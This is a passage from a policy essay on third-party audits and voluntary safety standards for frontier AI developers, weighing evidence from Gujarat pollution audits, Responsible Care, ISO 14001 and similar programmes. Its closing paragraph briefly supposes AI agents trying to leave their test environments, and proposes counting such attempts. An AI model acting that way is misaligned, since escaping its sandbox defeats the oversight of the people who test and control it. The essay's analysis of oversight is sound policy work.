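Citizen Portal reports that the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging auditors and a registry might lend credibility to bad ones. The concern about standards is reasonable, since Illinois requires its auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" but auditors of frontier AI have had little time to agree on any. The first compulsory audits will also start a year before California's registry opens, and the Accord's signatories have agreed to hire auditors before either state's rules apply.

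### The Gujarat experiment

All three laws let a company pay its auditor, and the best evidence on whether that matters comes from a study of factory pollution in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat for *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Heavily polluting plants there had to submit an independent audit every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

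The study covered 473 plants around the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly left about half under the existing system and changed four things for the others over two years:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
2. They paid auditors from a common pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000, which was often less than it cost to take the measurements.
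3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat visits more closely earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also made repeat visits to a sample of plants under the old system. At those plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because very low readings would have attracted more attention.

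Auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass under the new system, in which their income no longer depended on pleasing the plant. The result held when the researchers compared the same audit firms under both systems, so the difference did not come from assigning more honest firms to the new one.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured emissions at the plants directly and found that they averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). The drop was fairly small on average but concentrated among the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

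The researchers tested the four changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

### Which of those conditions AI audits meet

| Condition in the reformed system | Illinois audits from 2028 | Tests by government institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else chooses the auditor | No | Partly; the company can refuse access |
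| The company does not pay | No | Yes; taxpayers do |
| Someone rechecks a sample of the work | Not required | Sometimes, when two institutes test one model |
| Accurate auditors earn more | No | No |
| A regulator can penalise the company for what the auditor finds | Yes, for breaches of the Act | Not usually |

The new state rules are more like the system that failed in Gujarat. Auditors there already needed technical qualifications and certification, had to be recertified every two years, and could be removed for false reports. They also couldn't serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the Illinois audit provisions have no such limit. Illinois does forbid a developer to tie an auditor's pay to the audit's results, which addresses one of the problems the researchers described.

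Auditors in frontier AI also have far fewer potential clients. An audit team in Gujarat could take up to 15 plants a year, so a fully booked team would lose about 7% of its work if one client left. An auditor with four equally large AI developers as clients would lose 25%.

Rechecking an AI audit would also be harder than rechecking a pollution audit, where a second laboratory can measure the same pollutant at the same outlet ten days later, because two honest experts can disagree about whether a safeguard is "sufficient". Some of an AI auditor's work is easier to repeat. A second team could confirm that a test took place on the recorded date, run it again on the same version of the model, and compare the scores. Backchecks are therefore better suited to audits of whether a company followed its procedures than to judgments about whether a model is safe.

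### Whether a company can choose its own auditor

Defenders of company-chosen auditors compare them to financial auditors, whom companies also choose and pay. The head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supported California's registry, told legislators that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements". According to National Law Review, a company-selected auditor can still do a meaningful review if there are safeguards for the auditor's independence and the scope of the work.

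There are also practical arguments for letting developers choose their auditors. Few people can competently audit a frontier developer, and the company has to trust them with secrets that competitors and foreign governments want. A random draw from this small pool could produce someone who lacks the skills or works closely with a rival. Outsiders whom companies invited in have also delivered unwelcome findings, as Apollo did with Claude Opus 4 and METR and Redwood did at OpenAI.

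Those cases are weaker evidence than they look. A company that volunteers for a demanding review is probably more careful than average, so the selection effect applies here too. METR also doesn't charge developers for its evaluations, so it can't lose fees by being critical, although it still depends on developers for access. Once audits are compulsory, companies that only want a pass will look for auditors likely to give them one, and new firms will presumably form to meet that demand.

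Even if the law bans payment by results, an auditor can lose money by writing a critical report. Suppose an audit costs $2 million a year and the auditor hopes to keep the client for five years. After a critical first report, the company pays the full fee, as the law requires, but hires another auditor the next year. The first auditor loses the $8 million it hoped to earn over the remaining four years.

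The comparison with finance is also incomplete. Duflo and colleagues note that since 2002 a separate body has overseen the auditors of American public companies, and that it can decide who may audit, investigate auditors and fine them. The reform did not require companies to rotate auditors, although three former heads of the securities regulator had supported this. California's agency will be able to investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register, but AB 1405 does not require it to inspect auditors' work routinely.

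One compromise would be to let companies keep choosing their auditors and have the state recheck a sample of the work. Duflo and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because an auditor that wanted to be rehired would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. But their experiment did not test rechecking alone, and whether it would be enough probably depends on the penalty. An auditor that risked losing its registration, and with it every client in California, would have a good reason to report accurately even if doing so lost it one client.

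## What voluntary standards achieved in other industries

Duflo and colleagues measured pollution from factories in Gujarat and found that better audits reduced it. Nobody can measure the risk of an AI catastrophe that way, so the best evidence on whether voluntary standards change outcomes comes from older industries. American chemical manufacturing is the most useful case because, since 1987, the law has required larger plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals, whether or not they belong to a voluntary programme. Researchers can therefore compare members with non-members on the same measure.

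### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish between companies. In 1989 the industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt. Jennifer Nash, who has studied such codes, observes that trade associations impose them only in industries that the public sees as unsafe or untrustworthy.

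The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had over 100 management practices but no limits on pollution, according to King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Its pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much, so a company could have complied with a minor change such as using less office paper. Members set their own targets, as AI developers do in their safety frameworks, and assessed their own progress. One of the industry association's board members described its approach to enforcement as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

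#### Whether members improved faster

King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant its size in the same branch of the industry. The firms that joined Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, tended to be dirtier than others in their branch, and they then improved more slowly than non-members.

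Members and non-members differed in other ways too, so King and Lenox also used a method that in effect compares each firm with itself before and after it joined or left. The gap between the groups was then no longer statistically significant. This second test is fairly weak because most members joined at the start and few firms changed status later. But they found no sign with either method that membership helped.

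Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, and fell faster after Responsible Care began, but almost all of the acceleration came from companies outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have directed public pressure towards firms that had not joined. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency.

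In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that toxicity-weighted pollution was 15.9% higher at plants owned by members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, than at equivalent plants outside it. The average plant was cutting pollution by about 4% a year, so membership offset nearly four years of those reductions.

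The researchers handled the selection effect by using reasons for joining that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. For example, if Dow Chemical faced strict local rules at a plant in New Jersey, the whole company might be more likely to join Responsible Care. Its Louisiana plant would then enter the programme too, even though nothing had changed in Louisiana. The researchers could then see what happened to pollution at plants like the one in Louisiana. The method assumes that cleaner techniques do not spread between a company's plants. If they did, the programme would probably look more effective than it was.

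The size of the increase is less certain than the published figure suggests. In an earlier draft, which covered 2,735 plants and measured pollution per employee, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that the effect of membership was between a 2% decrease and a 12% increase. They also criticised King and Lenox for relying on plants' own reports of changes in output, because some plants filled in the reports so badly that a 20% fall might appear as 0.8, 8 or 80. The safest conclusion from this work is that Responsible Care did not reduce members' pollution and may have increased it.

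Members could pollute more without intending to deceive anyone. King and Lenox describe membership as a kind of insurance, because a company can point to it after an accident as evidence that it took care. If that protection also reduces outside pressure, managers have less reason to spend on cleaner equipment.

#### Accidents

The programme seems to have done better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership reduced accidents. It again looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the outcome, in this case pressure from pollution regulators.

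One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own staff, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. Managers therefore already want to avoid accidents, and a code helps them do so. Similarly, an AI developer has a strong interest in protecting its model weights from theft, but a weaker one in preventing customers from misusing the model against strangers.

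### What certification added

By 2002 Responsible Care was losing its purpose. Government rules covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988 (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*). The association replaced the codes with a management system and required every member to have it certified by an independent, accredited firm. Certification began in 2005, and members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007 and renew the certificate every three years after that.

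The critics had some influence on the programme's improvement. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King reports that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in it.

However, in the published version of their study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) could not detect any average effect of certification on pollution. They followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared the change in members' emissions after certification with the change at non-members over the same years. They used a method like Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's to correct for firms' choice to join.

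Members knew from 2002 that auditors were coming and could have made changes before 2005, which may have hidden a small effect. But the more likely explanation is that the auditors checked whether a company had procedures for setting and reviewing environmental goals, so a plant with unambitious goals could still be certified. The auditors in Gujarat, by contrast, measured pollution against a legal limit.

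### ISO 14001

ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management, has a better record, although it also certifies procedures. A company has to review its environmental practices, assign responsibilities and plan how to correct problems. It can declare its own compliance, but most of the standard's commercial value comes from certification by an outside body. ISO/IEC 42001 takes much the same approach to AI.

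In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution. By the end of 2001, 151 of them were certified to ISO 14001, a voluntary environmental management standard. Potoski and Prakash measured how long each facility was in breach of air pollution rules during 2000 and 2001, and they concluded that certification reduced that time by about 25 days a year.

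That estimate depends heavily on how they handled selection. They first modelled which facilities would seek a certificate, using information such as size, inspections, emissions and past breaches. They then compared compliance while allowing for unmeasured differences between facilities that joined and those that didn't. The averages they report are much closer together, at 11.4% of the time in breach for certified facilities and 12.5% for the others, a difference of about four days a year. Most of the 25 days therefore comes from the model's inference that certified facilities would otherwise have done worse than average. (The 12.5% is also hard to reconcile with the sample-wide average of 11.4% elsewhere in the paper, since 96% of the facilities had no certificate.)

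The model assumes that a facility's emissions affect its compliance only by influencing whether it seeks a certificate. Potoski and Prakash defend this assumption by arguing that air pollution rules mostly specify equipment and paperwork rather than emissions. They also got similar results from several other methods. They believe outside audits made the difference by discouraging companies from ignoring the standard after joining. Vidovic and colleagues' later results make that explanation less convincing, because certified members of Responsible Care had outside audits too.

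#### Later results

Potoski and Prakash found that facilities certified to ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, cut emissions more than others, but later studies have disagreed. *The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance* compared 66 Swedish manufacturers that had an environmental management system with 50 that did not, over 12 years. After accounting for how fast firms were improving before they adopted the system, it found no significant difference in any of six environmental areas.

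Arimura, Darnall and colleagues (2016), in *The effect of ISO 14001 on environmental performance*, found that the standard's effect varied by country and type of pollution. They also warned that the usual corrections for selection may be inadequate. Nemati (2019) describes the findings as "largely inconclusive".

Potoski and Prakash could be right that ISO 14001 improved compliance even if it did little for the environment, because a company can get better at obeying the law without polluting less, for example by keeping its permits in order. In their study, the certificate helped companies with legal compliance, which inspectors were already checking, and they do not claim that it would have worked if the law had been weaker.

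### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. Companies could join or leave freely, faced no penalty for missing the targets and received public recognition for taking part. Total releases reached the 50% target a year early, though some of the reduction came before the programme existed.

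Khanna and Damon (1999) studied how a voluntary programme affected chemical firms' emissions from 1991 to 1993. They modelled each firm's decision to join separately from its later emissions, because cleaner or more ambitious firms might have been more likely to volunteer. They found that participation led to a significant fall in emissions, and that public recognition and the hope of avoiding the costs of compulsory rules gave firms strong reasons to join.

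Innes and Sam (2008) report that Vidovic and Khanna argued in 2007 that the effect of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program on emissions disappears once researchers allow for changes over time that affected all firms. Gamper-Rabindran pointed out in 2006 that two of the program's 17 chemicals damage the ozone layer and that the law already required companies to phase them out. Without those two, she found no reduction in most industries.

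Several researchers, including Innes and Sam, still credit the 33/50 programme with real cuts, but its effect remains disputed even though it had unusually clear targets and public data for every participant. It is much harder to tell whether the Seoul commitments changed what AI developers do, and there are far fewer data.

### Comply or explain

The UK Corporate Governance Code for listed companies, which grew out of a 1992 report, has tiers much like "must, should, may". Companies must apply its principles and either comply with its provisions or explain why they haven't, while its guidance is optional. Under one provision, the chair should not serve for more than nine years, but a company can keep a chair for ten if it publishes its reasons, such as needing time to find a successor. The Code is voluntary, but stock market rules require companies to state whether they complied.

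Companies mostly choose to comply with the Code. The accounting firm Grant Thornton reported that nearly three-quarters of the 350 largest listed companies claimed full compliance in 2019. Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010) followed 245 non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004 and found that compliance rose, but that companies departing from the Code often gave standard explanations that told investors little. A 2009 study for the European Commission, covering similar codes across the EU, found the explanation inadequate in more than 60% of departures.

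These figures do not show that the Code caused the rise in compliance, because it applied to every company studied, which left no comparison group. They also describe boards and paperwork, not whether companies were better run. Arcot and Bruno found that companies that departed from the Code for good reasons performed better than those that complied fully. This supports letting firms depart from a "should", although successful companies may simply find it easier to give good reasons.

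British shareholders can vote against directors whose explanations for departing from the governance code they reject, although research suggests that they tolerate departures more readily while the share price is doing well. Readers of an AI safety framework usually have no such vote. When OpenAI explained in a safety report why GPT-5.3-Codex did not need certain safeguards, critics could dispute the explanation but could not make the company improve it. A non-binding recommendation is likely to affect AI developers only if someone with power similar to that of shareholders reads their reasons for not following it.

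### How the programmes compare

| | Responsible Care, before certification | Responsible Care, after certification | ISO 14001 | 33/50 | UK governance code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable outcome | No | No | No | Yes, cuts of 33% and 50% | Partly; board structure is easy to check |
| Outside checks | No | Of procedures | Usually, of procedures | No audits, but public data | Auditors review some statements |
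| Expulsion or sanction | Threatened, never used | Members must be certified | Certificate can lapse | No | For failing to report, not for departing |
| Credible threat of law | Yes | Law already covered much of it | Law already applied | Yes | Yes |
| Benefit reserved for members | Reputation, trade association services | Same, plus a certificate | Certificate that customers and officials recognise | Public recognition | No |
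| Effect | No cut in pollution; fewer accidents | No detectable further cut | Disputed | Disputed | More compliance, many poor explanations |

None of the five features guarantees success. King plausibly argues that effective programmes combine pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation with impartial evaluation, often by third parties. But Responsible Care faced the threat of regulation from the start and later added third-party checks, and its members' pollution still did not fall noticeably faster than other companies'. It never had a pollution target that outsiders could hold members to. The two programmes with some evidence of lower pollution or better compliance each had a specific goal, either a percentage cut or compliance with a set of legal rules.

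Benefits reserved for members also seem to matter. Ford required its suppliers to be certified to ISO 14001, so a supplier without certification could lose business. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) describe a Mexican programme in which a company with a "clean" certificate could in effect delay inspections and fines.

The nuclear industry may be the closest precedent for frontier AI, because it also consists of a few companies that fear a catastrophe. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees's judgement that it was highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. They note that the Institute twice showed its findings to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. But nuclear operators faced little competition from one another. A plant could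 stop for repairs without losing customers to a rival, whereas AI developers fear they would lose customers if they paused.

### Which features the AI standards have

| | Seoul commitments | White House Accord | EU Code of Practice | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable outcome | A publication deadline | Dated tasks | Risk tiers that each company defines | No |
| Outside checks | No common system | Auditors that companies hire | EU's AI Office | Certifiers |
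| Expulsion or sanction | No | No | Fines under the AI Act | Certificate can lapse |
| Credible threat of law | Some; EU rules were approaching | Uncertain in Congress; stronger in the states | Law already applies | Little |
| Benefit reserved for members | Reputation | Reputation, a part in setting standards | Simpler way to show compliance | Certificate for customers |

The EU Code has the most in common with the programmes that may have worked. It gives companies a practical way to meet a binding law, as ISO 14001 did for American factories. A regulator can check what they do, though each company sets its own limit on risk. The White House Accord looks more like Responsible Care. It followed incidents that damaged the whole industry's reputation, it focuses on internal controls, and nobody can expel a company that ignores it. Hiring auditors will make it stronger, but the chemical industry's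 experience suggests that auditors who check only procedures may not change much.

#### Limits of the comparison

These comparisons could mislead in either direction. King and Lenox studied about 1,500 firms, whereas 16 developers initially signed the Seoul commitments and six signed the Accord. With so few companies, one unusual developer could change the result, and no statistical method can fully separate the effect of a pledge from other differences between companies such as OpenAI and Mistral. Small numbers could also make self-regulation easier, because six companies can watch one another more closely than 1,500 can.

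AI also changes much faster than chemical manufacturing. Responsible Care took about five years to announce certification and complete the first audits, while Anthropic revised its safety policy five times in the first seven months of 2026. By the time a study had collected a decade of data, the standards it described, and probably the models, would no longer exist. But developers can change their procedures without rebuilding a factory, so a good standard might have an effect sooner.

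The hardest problem is measuring the outcome. A plant releases chemicals every year, so researchers can see small improvements long before anyone is harmed. Catastrophes are rare, so a year without one is weak evidence of safety. For this reason, King and Lenox chose not to judge chemical companies by their accidents, though later researchers with more data did. King and Lenox also warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries, because it relied on unusually detailed public reports that the United States required.

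AI regulators could require both signatories and non-signatories to publish something similar, such as a count of how often their agents try to leave their test environments. But a company that monitors its agents closely would find more attempts than one that barely monitors them. King and Lenox suspected a similar problem in their own data, where Responsible Care members may have appeared to pollute more partly because they reported their emissions more carefully.
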